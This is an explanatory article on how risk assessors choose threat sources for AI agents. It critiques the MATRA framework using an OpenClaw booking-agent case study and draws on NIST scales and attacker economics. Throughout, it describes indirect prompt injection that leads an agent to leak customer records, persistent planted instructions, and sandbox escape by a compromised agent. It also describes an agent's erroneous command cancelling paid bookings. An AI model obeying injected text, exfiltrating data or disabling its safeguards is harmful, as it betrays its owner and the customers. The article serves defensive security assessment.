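# Leaving threat sources out of AI agent risk assessments when they lack intent or a path to the target

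## Threat sources, impact scenarios and why assessors narrow the list

A security risk assessment is a structured estimate of what could go wrong with a computer system, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Assessors begin by choosing which attackers and accidents to consider, and they don't estimate the likelihood of attacks by anyone they leave out. The list of candidates is long for an AI agent because an agent may act on text from people its owner has never met.

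A threat source is a person, group, state, accident or failure that could cause harm through a system. An impact scenario is a named harm to a named asset, such as the theft of customer records from a database. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing AI agents in which the assessor drops a threat source from an impact scenario if the source has no credible intent to cause that harm or no viable way to reach the system.

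### An AI agent and an attack on it

An AI agent is a language model that plans a task and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a command shell, an email account, a database or a web browser. Suppose a developer who runs a small online booking service lets an agent answer the support email. A customer sends a file that contains, in invisible characters, an instruction to look up the other customers' records and email them to an outside address. The agent opens the file because reading support email is its job, reads the hidden instruction with the rest of the contents, and follows it.

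Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read anyway, rather than typing them into its chat window. It works because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Van hamme and colleagues, who also give the booking example, compare it to the older trick of smuggling program code into a computer, because the agent acts on the injected text with whatever permissions it already has. Current defences make the attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out.

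This affects who belongs in an assessment. The customer in the example needed no password and no technical skill beyond writing a plausible message. Anyone whose words reach the agent, whether by email, web page or shared file, has at least part of a route into the system.

### Risk, kinds of harm and attack trees

MATRA builds on the practice of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (Special Publication 800-30, Revision 1, 2012), risk depends on how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Likelihood combines the chance that an attacker starts the attack, or that the accident occurs, with the chance that the event then does damage. Estimates of either chance mean little unless they cover a stated period, such as the next year.

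The harm comes in three kinds. A loss of confidentiality means information reaches someone who should not have it, as when the customer records leave the database. A loss of integrity means someone or something has changed information wrongly, as when the agent cancels bookings that customers have paid for or sends messages in the developer's name that the developer never approved. A loss of availability means people cannot use the system, for instance because the agent runs a query so heavy that the database stalls and the booking site goes down.

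An impact scenario pins one of these kinds of harm to one asset and says concretely what happens. To find out how likely it is, the assessor draws an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the scenario down into what an attacker would have to achieve and the ways of achieving it. Bruce Schneier described the technique in 1999, long before anyone applied it to language models. For the stolen customer records, part of the tree looks like this:

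- Impact scenario: customer records leave the database
  - Objective: make the agent follow the attacker's instructions
    - Technique: indirect prompt injection
      - Vector: hidden text in a support email
      - Vector: hidden text on a web page the agent visits
  - Objective: get the records out
    - Technique: sending them with one of the agent's tools
      - Vector: an email to the attacker
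      - Vector: a web request from the command shell

The attacker has to achieve both objectives but needs only one working vector under each. A vector is a specific route through a particular system, so the bottom row of the tree differs between agents even where the upper rows are the same. Assessors do most of their work on this row because they have to judge how well each vector would work against existing protections.

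### NIST's threat sources

NIST sorts threat sources into four types, and the type determines what the assessor has to rate.

| Type | What it covers | Examples | What the assessor rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Individuals, groups, organisations or states that seek to exploit an organisation's dependence on computer systems | Outsider, insider, competitor, supplier, customer, nation-state | Capability, intent, targeting |
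| Accidental | Mistakes that people make in their everyday work | Ordinary user, administrator | Range of effects |
| Structural | Failures of equipment, software or environmental controls through ageing, exhausted resources and the like | Storage, power supply, operating system | Range of effects |
| Environmental | Disasters and outages outside the organisation's control | Fire, flood, loss of telecommunications | Range of effects |

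Several threat sources can cause the same event. A server may go down because of an outside attack, a malicious administrator, an honest mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut, and an assessor who has considered one of these has not covered the others.

Only hostile sources have capability, intent and targeting. NIST gives each a five-step scale. *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber Threat Level?*, a MITRE Corporation paper by Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, has the plainest definitions. Its scales match NIST's almost word for word, and Bodeau also belonged to the working group behind the NIST guide. Capability covers an adversary's resources, skill, knowledge and opportunity. Intent covers the outcomes the adversary seeks, the consequences it wants to avoid, and how strongly it cares about either. Targeting covers how narrowly and persistently the adversary aims at a particular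 organisation or activity.

An adversary's levels of capability, intent and targeting often differ. Bodeau and colleagues describe an extremist group that wants to disrupt critical infrastructure and picks out one organisation known for weak security. On their five-level scale, the group scores three for capability, five for intent and four for targeting. Their method lets the organisation prepare for a level-five adversary, using the highest score, or a level-three adversary, using the lowest, provided that it treats all its adversaries the same way.

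### Two hundred and ten combinations

Assessors leave out some threat sources to limit the amount of work. Van hamme and colleagues adapt NIST's taxonomy into ten kinds of hostile source: outsider, insider, privileged insider, ad hoc group, established group, competitor, supplier, partner, customer and nation-state. The booking service's agent involves seven assets: its access keys, the messaging accounts, the workspace files, its stored conversations and memory, the agent software, the production database, and the customers, whom an attacker could deceive through messages that seem to come from the developer. Each asset can suffer three kinds of harm.

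10 sources × 7 assets × 3 kinds of harm = 210 combinations

For each of the 210 scenarios, somebody has to answer a question such as "how bad would it be if a supplier altered the agent's memory?" That work comes before anyone draws an attack tree, and the count excludes accidents. Including the trusted insider, an eleventh hostile source on NIST's list, would bring the count to 231. Connecting the agent to one more asset, such as a calendar, would add 30 scenarios to the original 210, while dropping a source would remove 21.

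The count somewhat overstates the work. Some combinations make no sense for a given system, and the assessor can quickly dismiss them. Others have similar impacts, because a leaked customer list does much the same damage whoever leaked it, and MATRA lets the assessor rate such sources as a group. But grouping saves effort only when rating impact. Likelihood still depends on who is attacking. A vector that an unskilled customer can't use may be easy for a state, so the assessor may have to score the same tree again for each remaining source.

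Risk assessors outside AI also narrow the list of threats. NIST expects an assessment to cover the whole range of threats adequately, but concedes that limited resources may force the assessor to work in general terms and go into detail only where the purpose of the assessment requires it. It also warns that attack trees can generate many scenarios with nearly the same level of risk, and that the analyst needs a way to limit them to a reasonable subset.

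Instead of leaving sources out, an assessor could combine all ten hostile sources into a single "attacker" and face 21 questions rather than 210. This makes the assessment less precise, because a single attacker must have a single level of skill. If the assessor sets that level high enough to represent a nation-state, almost every vector looks easy and the assessment no longer helps anyone decide what to fix first. If the assessor sets it at the level of an annoyed customer, the assessment still excludes nation-states, but the exclusion is harder to see.

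### Intent and access as a gate

The rule in MATRA keeps threat sources separate and removes individual pairings of a source with an impact scenario. A competitor might stay in the analysis for the theft of the customer list but drop out for the corruption of the agent's memory, if the assessor can see why it would want the list but not why it would tamper with the memory. A pairing is removed if the source lacks either intent or a path to the target, so the rule excludes both a hostile source with no route to the agent and a trusted supplier with access but no motive.

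NIST's guide makes a similar-sounding point about threat events, which are the things an attacker does. It observes that knowing an attacker's intent and targeting helps an organisation "narrow the set of threat events" most relevant to consider. If a criminal group wants money, for example, the assessor can concentrate on theft and extortion and spend less time on silent sabotage, but the group itself stays on the list of threat sources.

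The NIST process lets an organisation exclude both threat sources and threat events. The organisation decides which sources are in scope and records each decision in a yes-or-no column of the template. It discards events that it judges irrelevant, with cautious organisations considering a wider range than tolerant ones. It may also discard an event if it has identified no adversary capable of carrying it out, and capability is the only adversary characteristic for which NIST expressly permits elimination. The assessor rates intent and targeting only for hostile sources already in scope, and uses the ratings to help estimate how likely an attack is. In MATRA, the assessor uses intent and access to decide whether a source is in scope, and considers capability only when scoring the vectors.

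For the lowest likelihood ratings, the two approaches give nearly the same result. NIST reasons that adversaries who are not actively targeting an organisation are not expected to attack it, which is close to saying that the assessor can ignore them. However, an assessor following NIST still records a likelihood and a reason for it, and the reason has to allow for threat shifting, in which an adversary changes timing, target, resources or method in response to defences. A colleague can dispute that low rating or revise it next year, whereas a pairing excluded at the gate has no rating to revise. Being able to revise a rating matters because, as Bodeau and colleagues point out, intent, capability and targeting all change over time, and most organisations know at best what they and their peers have already seen.

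The second condition, a viable path to the target, also has no exact equivalent in NIST's scheme. Targeting describes where an adversary is aiming, whereas a viable path depends on the system as much as on the adversary. The closest concept is probably "opportunity", which Bodeau and colleagues count as part of capability. Van hamme and colleagues call this path sometimes an access path and sometimes a targeting path, and treat the filter as having dealt with both intent and targeting.

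A pass/fail filter also hides differences among the sources that pass it. MATRA considers intent and targeting only in the filter, so its likelihood for an attack vector depends only on whether the attacker has the skill and whether the protections would hold. Two equally skilled competitors receive the same score even if one has only a slight interest in the customer list and the other is determined to get it. If the assessor judges the slight interest not credible, that competitor receives no score.

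## The rule in the MATRA framework, worked through on one agent

The agent in the booking example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that its user runs on an ordinary computer and instructs through a chat app. Van hamme and colleagues use it to demonstrate MATRA from start to finish. Their case study shows how the exclusion rule works in practice and how far another assessor could check its use.

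### Where the rule acts

In MATRA, the assessor first draws a data flow diagram of the system, which shows the programs, data stores and outside parties and how information moves between them. The assessor uses the diagram to list the system's assets. The people responsible for the business then rate how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be for each asset, and the assessor derives impact scenarios from those ratings. Next, the assessor builds attack trees using published catalogues of attack techniques, rates each vector, and combines the ratings up the tree to get a risk score.

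The assessor applies the exclusion rule twice during the impact assessment. The first time, the assessor considers the deployment as a whole and selects the threat sources that have a credible motive and a viable access path to the system. The assessor then applies the same two tests to each selected source in each scenario, and drops any source-scenario pair that fails either test.

A mistake in the deployment-wide selection has a larger effect because it removes the source from every scenario at once, which in this case study means nine. The assessor then never considers the source against each scenario separately, which might have kept one of the pairs in the assessment. For example, an assessor may see no reason for a foreign state to attack a small booking platform. That may be right for eight of the scenarios but wrong for the ninth, the theft of records that show where a particular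 person will be on a given day.

The assessor judges a threat source's capability in the attack tree, after filtering out sources that lack intent or access. By then, the assessor has a specific attack vector to compare that capability with. For example, someone who can't write attack code may still be able to write a convincing email.

### The deployment and its nine scenarios

In the case study, a solo developer runs an online booking platform for business customers, with OpenClaw on the workstation as a helper. The developer sends most instructions through the messaging app Telegram, such as asking the agent to check the latest sign-ups, find out why a customer is getting errors, or deploy a fix to the test server. A community-made email plugin lets the agent read and answer support messages. The agent can also run shell commands, operate a web browser, read and change files, send messages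 on several channels, and search its long-term memory. It uses Anthropic's Claude as its language model.

Much of the danger comes from what the agent can access. Its workspace contains the product's source code and a file with the live database password and the keys to outside services. The website, payment system and reporting dashboard all use that database, so the agent works on the only authoritative copy of the customer data. Sandboxing, which would confine the agent's commands to an isolated part of the machine, is off because that is OpenClaw's default.

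Several parties can supply text or code to this agent. Customers can email it, and anyone can publish a web page that it may later read. Outsiders can also message it on Telegram, so Van hamme and colleagues worry about openly typed malicious instructions as well as hidden ones. The maker of the email plugin wrote code that the developer installed, and Anthropic supplies the model's output.

From the seven assets the case study derives these impact scenarios:

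| Label | Asset | Scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS1 | Access keys | Someone copies out the keys to outside services | High |
| IS2 | Messaging accounts | The agent sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts | High |
| IS3 | Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak | High |
| IS4 | Memory | Someone plants false material in the long-term memory | Moderate |
| IS5 | Database | Heavy queries disrupt the booking platform and payments | High |
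| IS6 | Database | Someone copies out customer details and booking records | High |
| IS7 | Agent software | A configuration change weakens the security controls | High |
| IS8 | Database | Booking or invoice records become corrupt | High |
| IS9 | Customers | The agent's messages trick customers into giving up passwords | High |

The impact matrix rates 12 of the 21 combinations of asset and harm and treats the rest as not applicable to this deployment. The case study reduces these 12 ratings to nine scenarios. It merges the confidentiality and integrity ratings for deceiving customers into one scenario, and it leaves out two other ratings. One is for the loss of the agent itself, rated Moderate. The other is for tampering with the workspace files, rated High for a hostile source. Those files include the platform's source code and deployment scripts, so an attacker who altered them might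 get a back door into the product. The case study doesn't explain why the tampering has no scenario of its own.

### Four sources kept

The case study keeps three hostile sources and one accidental one. The reasons it gives are short enough to set out in full:

| Source kept | Capability | Access path | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious customer | Low | Support email | "Clear motivation", not specified |
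| Competitor | Moderate | Email or poisoned web pages | Targets the customer database or the source code |
| Opportunistic outsider | Low to moderate | Web pages that the agent reads while browsing | None given |
| Accident | Not rated | Needs none, because the agent runs its tools without human confirmation | Does not apply |

Van hamme and colleagues call the malicious customer the most realistic of the hostile sources. The agent has to read support email, which is a legitimate channel, and an attack through it requires little of the attacker. The accident is included because an error by the language model can do serious damage without an attacker. Under MATRA, assessors must always include accidents when an agent runs tools autonomously.

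The access column is complete, so a reader can check every route against the data flow diagram. The motive column is nearly empty and states no aim for the customer or the outsider. This gap matters when the assessor moves on to individual scenarios, because a customer who wants a refund has an obvious interest in altering an invoice but perhaps none in reading other people's bookings. Without a stated aim, nobody can tell which of the nine scenarios the "clear motivation" covers.

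The case study names the database and the source code as the competitor's targets, which suggests theft. It then scores the competitor against IS5, in which the booking platform goes down. The written reason for the competitor doesn't quite cover an outage, and the case study gives no separate reason for this pairing, though a motive is easy to imagine, since customers who can't book on one platform may move to another.

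### Seven hostile sources left out

MATRA's taxonomy has ten hostile entries, and the deployment-wide selection leaves out seven of them, namely the insider, the privileged insider, the ad hoc group, the established group, the supplier, the partner and the nation-state. The four selected sources also exclude equipment failures and natural disasters, which NIST treats as threat sources in their own right. Pairing all ten hostile sources with the nine scenarios would give 90 pairs. Pairing only the three selected gives 27, so the selection removed 63 pairs in one step.

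The case study gives no reasons for leaving out the seven, but a reader can supply some. A developer who works alone has no employees, which rules out most insiders. An organised criminal group might attack through the same web pages as the opportunistic outsider, though its skill would probably exceed a rating of Low to Moderate. A nation-state may have no interest in the platform.

Leaving out suppliers is harder to justify. The deployment depends on at least two, the plugin's maker and the model's provider, and both have a path to the agent through what they supply. The rule could therefore exclude them only for lack of intent, and the case study doesn't discuss their intent.

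It is also not entirely clear which test the case study used to select its threat sources. MATRA's general instructions tell the practitioner to select sources with a credible motivation and a viable access path, but the case study describes its four sources as those "whose capability and access realistically intersect with the deployment's attack surface". A nation-state has the capability and can publish a web page as easily as anyone else, so it meets the case study's criteria, but it may lack the motivation that the general instructions require. The absence of nation-states is therefore puzzling if the assessor used the case study's wording. It makes sense under the general instructions, but the assessor should have written down the judgement about motive.

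Using capability to exclude sources at this point would also count it twice, since the assessor rates it again for every vector. The assessor could then exclude a weak attacker before noticing that one of the vectors requires almost no skill. That didn't happen in the case study, which treats the weakest hostile source as the most realistic.

### From a vector to a score

The assessor gives each vector two ratings of Low, Moderate or High. One is the skill that the vector requires. The other is the residual success likelihood, meaning the chance that the vector works given the protections already in place. Comparing the required skill with the attacker's capability gives the capability fit:

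| Attacker's capability | Vector needs low skill | Vector needs moderate skill | Vector needs high skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The assessor then combines the fit with the residual success likelihood to get the likelihood of the vector:

| Capability fit | Residual likelihood low | Residual likelihood moderate | Residual likelihood high |
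|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

Moving up the tree, the assessor takes the highest rating wherever the attacker has a choice of vectors, and the lowest wherever the attacker has to achieve several objectives. The result is the likelihood of the scenario. The last matrix sets it against the impact:

| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
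|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate (3) | High (6) | Very High (9) |
| Moderate | Low (2) | Moderate (4) | High (6) |
| Low | Very Low (1) | Low (2) | Moderate (3) |

The number in brackets is the product of the two levels, each scored from 1 to 3. A scenario with High impact therefore scores at least 3, however good the protections are. Only an exclusion removes such a pair from the list.

For accidents, MATRA replaces the capability fit with an inherent likelihood, which is the chance that the mistake occurs at all. The result can't be higher than that likelihood.

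Taking the highest and lowest ratings is quick but doesn't combine probabilities correctly. If three independent vectors each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, yet the assessor passes up only the rating for 30%. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the method may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. It can also overestimate risk. If an attacker needs to achieve two independent objectives and each has a 50% chance, the chance of achieving both is 25%, but the score is based on the rating for 50%.

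The ratings come from expert judgement, so the case study keeps the scales coarse and shows the rating at every point of the tree so that someone else can audit it. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that results from attack tests or operating logs could improve the ratings later.

### Theft of the customer records

IS6 pairs the malicious customer with the theft of other customers' data. The agent can read the hidden instructions and send out the records in a single turn, before the developer sees anything.

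Making the agent obey takes no technical sophistication, so even a customer with Low capability has a High fit. Present defences don't reliably stop the model from obeying, so the residual likelihood is also High, and the combination is High. The combination would still be High if an assessor thought that hiding text took moderate skill and lowered the fit to Moderate.

The case study covers several vectors for getting the records out. The agent can send them with curl, a command-line program for transferring data, or by email. It can also put them in the web address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches images automatically, so the attacker's server receives the records in the request without anyone clicking. An ordinary link works the same way but needs a click, which lowers its residual likelihood to Moderate. Because the other vectors remain open, the likelihood of this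 objective is also High. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two objectives' likelihoods, so it is High, and with High impact the risk is Very High (9).

Suppose the developer now turns on the sandbox. The agent's shell commands then run inside Docker, a program that isolates software in a container, and the container has no network connection. The residual likelihood for curl drops to Low, but the score stays at 9 because the tool that sends email runs outside the container and Telegram fetches the image on a different machine.

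| Configuration | Agent obeys attacker | Records get out | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox without network | High | High | High | Very High (9) |
| Sandbox, email allow-list and output sanitisation | High | Low | Low | Moderate (3) |

Two more controls bring the score down. An email allow-list limits the addresses the agent may write to, and output sanitisation strips or rewrites web addresses that contain encoded data before a reply reaches Telegram. With both in place, Van hamme and colleagues rate every way of getting the records out as Low. Either control alone would achieve little, because the assessor takes the highest rating among the open vectors. The rating for making the agent obey stays High throughout, because the agent's job is to read customer email.

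The Low rating for email looks too low for the malicious customer, who writes to the support address and whom the agent is supposed to answer. If the allow-list contains customers' addresses, as it must for the agent to answer support email unaided, the customer can use the hidden instruction to get the records sent in the reply. The same list would protect much better against a competitor who isn't a customer. So how well a protection works can depend on who the source is, but sources in MATRA's matrices can differ only in capability.

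The sandbox may also be less secure than the tree implies. MITRE's (2026) investigation of OpenClaw describes how an adversary who has compromised the agent could change its configuration to switch off user confirmation, break out of the sandbox and run shell commands on the host machine. That would reopen the curl route. MATRA includes weakened security controls as a separate scenario (IS7), but the IS6 score doesn't account for changes to the sandbox.

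### A stalled database and a bad update

The other two scored scenarios also concern the database. In IS5, the threat source is the competitor, which has Moderate capability. It hides an instruction in a web page that the developer asks the agent to research, and the agent runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 10,000 bookings, the query produces 100 million rows. It ties up the database's processor and connections, and the platform goes down for everyone. By default, the risk is Very High (9). A time limit on queries, a cost check before they run and a cap on connections reduce the second objective to Low, which lowers the risk to Moderate (3).

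IS8 has no attacker. The developer tells the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid command that omits the word "unpaid", so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system attempts refunds. The inherent likelihood of such an error is Moderate and nothing stops the agent from changing the database, so the likelihood stays Moderate and the risk is High (6). Giving the agent a read-only database account lowers the risk to Moderate (3). Sandboxing doesn't help in either scenario, because the agent needs the database to do its work.

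The score of 6 assumes a High impact, but the impact matrix gives that rating to deliberate corruption of the database and rates accidental corruption Moderate. Moderate likelihood and Moderate impact would give a score of 4, which the read-only account would reduce to 2. The list of nine scenarios gives each scenario a single impact rating, so the score doesn't reflect the matrix's distinction between the two sources.

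### What the case study records

The case study contains three fully scored trees: the customer against IS6, the competitor against IS5 and the accident against IS8. The first two are the only scored trees for the 27 hostile pairs. A reader can't tell whether the assessor dropped the other 25 or kept them without printing the scores. Van hamme and colleagues repeat the exclusion rule beside the impact matrix, but they don't list any excluded pairs or give a reason for any exclusion.

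The impact matrix has one "adversarial" column for all hostile sources, because a compromise does the same damage to the business whoever is behind it. This is reasonable for rating impact, since splitting the column by source would produce three identical columns. But it means the matrix can't show which hostile pairs were dropped, as it might have with one column per source.

Accidents have their own column in the matrix, with dashes for accidental leaks of the customer records and of the workspace files. A dash means that the combination doesn't apply to this deployment. But an agent that answers support email could attach the wrong customer's booking to a reply, and the case study doesn't explain why it rules this out. Because the matrix shows the dash, readers can at least find the decision and dispute it.

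The case study explains its omitted attack vectors better than its omitted threat sources. Each tree leaves out vectors that the system's design makes irrelevant to the scenario. Vectors for smuggling data out don't appear where the harm is corruption, and heavy queries appear only where the harm is a stalled database. The stated purpose is to keep each tree realistic and avoid double counting. An equally short note could have explained why seven threat sources are missing.

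Source selection is not among the limitations the paper states, though a published case study has limited space and an assessor working for a client might keep fuller notes. The stated limitations concern the experts' judgement, the way ratings combine, the use of a single agent rather than several working together, and the lack of a separate analysis of privacy threats. The closest is a warning that an attack tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues behind it. Van hamme and colleagues add that such gaps are easy to locate, because a newly discovered technique points to the objectives and scenarios it affects. This works for techniques, but a missing attacker leaves no gap in the tree, because the branches stand for objectives, techniques and vectors. CISPA, a German research centre for information security, lists the paper under the date 10 July 2026 with the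 same abstract as in May, so the listing shows no sign of a revised selection.

### Other threat models of the same agent

Other assessments of OpenClaw include people whom the case study leaves out, such as someone else with an account on the same computer. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, such a user could read the agent's session data and conversation logs if the folder that holds them has loose permissions. Its *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis* rates this risk Critical and recommends restricting the folder to its owner. If a developer is the only user of the workstation, one sentence would be enough to justify leaving this source out.

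The case study has opportunistic outsiders reach the agent only through web pages, but OpenClaw's own threat model includes other routes. Its *MITRE ATLAS framework* section lists strangers who scan the internet for exposed gateways, the programs that connect agents to their message channels. It rates the remaining risk as Medium, although a gateway by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. It also lists people who send test messages to find out which accounts an AI manages, and rates this risk as Low because the discovery is of little use by itself.

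The web-page route is well supported. MITRE describes a demonstration by researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, in which hidden instructions on a malicious page got the model to silently use a tool that could run commands without restriction. The attack then planted lasting instructions in the agent's future system prompts, the standing text that the model receives before each task, and the researchers could send new commands from a remote server. Because the agent has to visit the page only once, an outsider is a more serious threat than if they had to lure it back every time. The attack used a trick that abuses OpenClaw's internal control markers, which was presumably hard to invent but may be easy to copy now that it is published. The capability rating for an opportunistic outsider therefore depends on whether the assessor assumes the outsider has to invent such a trick or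 can copy one.

The widest disagreement is over suppliers. Among the data flows in its threat model, OpenClaw includes the passage of code from ClawHub, a public source of add-ons called skills, to the agent. OpenClaw's *Collection and exfiltration (AML.TA0009, AML.TA0010)*, named after two categories in MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers three ways of losing data:

| Threat | Route | Remaining risk |
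|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials | A malicious skill reads configuration files and passwords | Critical |
| Data sent to an outside web address | Prompt injection | High |
| Messages containing sensitive data | Prompt injection | Medium |

The project scans skills for suspicious patterns, but the rating is Critical because a skill runs with the agent's own privileges and without a sandbox. MATRA's case study includes the harm, theft of access keys, as IS1. But none of its sources would cause that harm through a skill, since the three hostile ones come in by email or through web pages.

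The OpenClaw pages avoid the omission because they don't choose among sources. They call the adversary only an "attacker", and their ratings don't depend on who is attacking or why. An assessor adding the malicious skill to MATRA would have to decide what kind of source its author is. The author could count as a supplier, because the developer installs the code willingly, or as an outsider, because the developer has never dealt with that person. The case study excludes suppliers and gives outsiders only the web as a way in, so the pair would be missing under either label.

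## Testing for credible intent

MATRA requires the assessor to answer yes or no on intent for every source-scenario pair, but it doesn't define intent. Van hamme and colleagues tell the assessor to keep sources with "credible motivation", then describe the same step as filtering out actors that "lack intent". These are different tests, because many people would gain from a copy of a booking platform's customer records, but hardly any of them will ever try to steal one.

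### Four meanings of intent

An assessor who says that a source has intent could mean any of four things:

- General hostility: the source wishes the organisation harm, or makes a practice of harming organisations like it.
- A motive to gain: the source would be better off if the harm happened.
- A wish for this particular harm: the source wants this effect on this asset.
- A decision to act: the source has made up its mind to attack and may be preparing.

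The competitor in the booking case shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose it is a rival platform of about the same size, with no record of breaking the law. These are the verdicts an assessor would probably reach on three of the nine scenarios:

| Meaning of intent | Theft of customer records (IS6) | Platform outage (IS5) | False material in the agent's memory (IS4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General hostility | Drop | Drop | Drop |
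| Motive to gain | Keep | Keep | Doubtful |
| Wish for this particular harm | Keep | Drop | Drop |
| Decision to act | Drop | Drop | Drop |

The rival could use the records to approach the customers directly, and an outage might lead some of them to switch to the rival. But its stated targets cover only theft, so an assessor who reads "intent" strictly, as a wish to cause the specific harm, would leave out the outage. The case study scores the pairing of the rival with an outage at 9.

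General hostility can't serve as MATRA's test of intent at the scenario stage, because the answer is the same for all nine scenarios. It could only help with the earlier selection of threat sources for the whole deployment. Requiring a decision to act is too strict, because an assessor will rarely see evidence of one before the attack. Assessors can easily apply this standard without meaning to, for example by writing "we have no sign that they are planning anything".

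An assessor can judge from a desk whether a source has a motive to gain, but this test excludes few sources because almost anyone can use money. Requiring a wish to cause the particular harm excludes more, and is closest to MATRA's instruction to drop a source that lacks credible intent "for a given scenario". However, it can miss attackers who cause that harm only as a step towards another. Hardly anyone wants to corrupt an agent's memory for its own sake, but a false memory could make the agent send customer records to the wrong address a week later.

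*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents against attacks, counts contaminated memory twice for this reason. It is a harm when an attacker gets the agent to store unsafe content, and a way in when the content is already there and the agent acts on it. The right question for an assessor is whether a corrupted memory would help the competitor get the customer list. It would, so the pair stays in the assessment. An assessor who asks instead whether the competitor wants a corrupted memory will wrongly drop the pair. The same goes for weakened security controls (IS7), which are useful to an attacker mainly for what they make possible.

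These four meanings of intent are still coarse. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, relates adversary intent to goals, effects on computer systems, consequences for the organisation, timeframe, persistence and stealth. A competitor could want the customer list but be unwilling to attempt an attack that takes months or might become public.

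### NIST's intent scale

An assessor who wants a threshold might look for one in the five-level scale for intent in NIST's guide. Each level describes what the adversary is after and how much it cares about getting caught or revealing its methods:

| Level | Score out of 10 | What the adversary seeks | Concern about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 10 | To undermine, severely impede or destroy a core mission or business function | Only where exposure would obstruct its goals |
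| High | 8 | To undermine or impede critical aspects of a core mission or business function, or get into a position to do so later | Strong |
| Moderate | 5 | To obtain or change specific critical or sensitive information, or to usurp or disrupt computer resources from a foothold in the systems | Some, particularly in long attacks |
| Low | 2 | To obtain critical or sensitive information, or to usurp or disrupt computer resources | None |
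| Very Low | 0 | To usurp, disrupt or deface computer resources | None |

The lowest level describes an adversary with modest aims, such as a vandal, who "seeks to usurp, disrupt, or deface" the organisation's resources. No level describes a source that wants nothing, so the scale has no threshold below which an assessor could say that intent is absent. Because the lowest level has a score of 0, a spreadsheet that multiplies scores would wrongly treat a vandal as no risk.

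The scale starts where it does because NIST's glossary defines an adversary as someone who "conducts or has the intent to conduct detrimental activities". Anyone an assessor rates on the scale has therefore already passed a yes-or-no test for intent or conduct.

An organisation could still set its own cut-off and drop every adversary rated Very Low, but that would be a poor choice in the booking case. A vandal who only wants to take a website down is trying to cause the outage in IS5, which the developer rates High. The scale measures the adversary's ambition, and an agent with unrestricted access to the live database lets even someone with little ambition do a lot of damage.

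The scale also barely measures how determined an adversary is. In Bodeau and colleagues' version, adversaries at the top two levels act "with determination" and "with great determination", but NIST's version omits both phrases. A customer who is furious about one invoice and tries every week for a year to get it changed would still be rated no higher than Moderate. NIST's targeting scale does cover persistence, but only in adversaries who go after a specific organisation or kind of information.

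### Why many feasible attacks never happen

The best case for testing intent comes from economics. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain why most internet users seem to come to no harm in a given year, although many take few precautions. It argues that someone who attacks people in bulk must make a profit on average, and that many attacks that would work on somebody lose money overall.

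Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, puts the condition in one line:

E[G] − C > 0

G is the gain from an attack, and E[G] is its average over all attempts, including failed ones. C is the full cost, including finding suitable victims and turning access into money. If E[G] is less than C, a financially motivated attacker has no reason to go ahead, even if the attack is technically possible.

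Florêncio and Herley illustrate this with people who use their dog's name as a bank password. Suppose that 1% of users do so, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of users, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. The attack then gets into one account for every million users attacked. An attack this simple would also attract competitors. If 100 attackers try it, they all get into the same accounts and share the proceeds, so the average return falls by another factor of 100. If each account holds $100, each attacker earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per user attacked. A user with this weak password is therefore still fairly safe from this attack.

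An attacker could avoid the waste by picking victims more carefully, but careful picking is hard when good victims are rare. Let d be the fraction of the population that is worth attacking, and T the fraction of attacks that must pay off for the attacker to break even. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a way of sorting people for which, when d is small,

true positive rate ÷ false positive rate ≥ T ÷ d

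If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sorting method must be at least 500 times as likely to pick out a good target as a bad one. Herley gives figures for mammograms that put this ratio at about 14.5, and doctors have had decades of practice and millions of cases to learn from. An attacker can always raise the ratio by going after only the most obvious targets, but then misses most of the other good ones.

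Some attacks don't occur because the attacker has a better option. Researchers found a way to make European card terminals accept a card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley point out that thieves had little use for it, since the same terminals accepted American cards that had no PIN. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers also have a reason to delay, because developing an attack on a newly found weakness has a large fixed cost. Delay gives an assessor a weaker reason to exclude a threat than evidence that the attack won't occur at all, because the exclusion is valid only until the delay ends.

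This supports a motive test based on expected gain. An assessor may have good reason to think that a criminal group won't spend a week studying one solo developer to write a convincing message. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs victims whose high value is visible from outside. A small booking platform doesn't look like a high-value target.

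But the argument covers less of the booking case than it first seems to, because it is about attackers who choose among many possible targets and don't care whom they hit. Florêncio and Herley contrast them with an attacker who wants one particular person and will choose the attack on that person with the best chance of success for its cost. A competitor or an aggrieved customer starts with a target already chosen, and so has no search costs. The economics therefore give some reason to leave strangers out of the assessment, but very little reason to leave out people who already have dealings with the developer.

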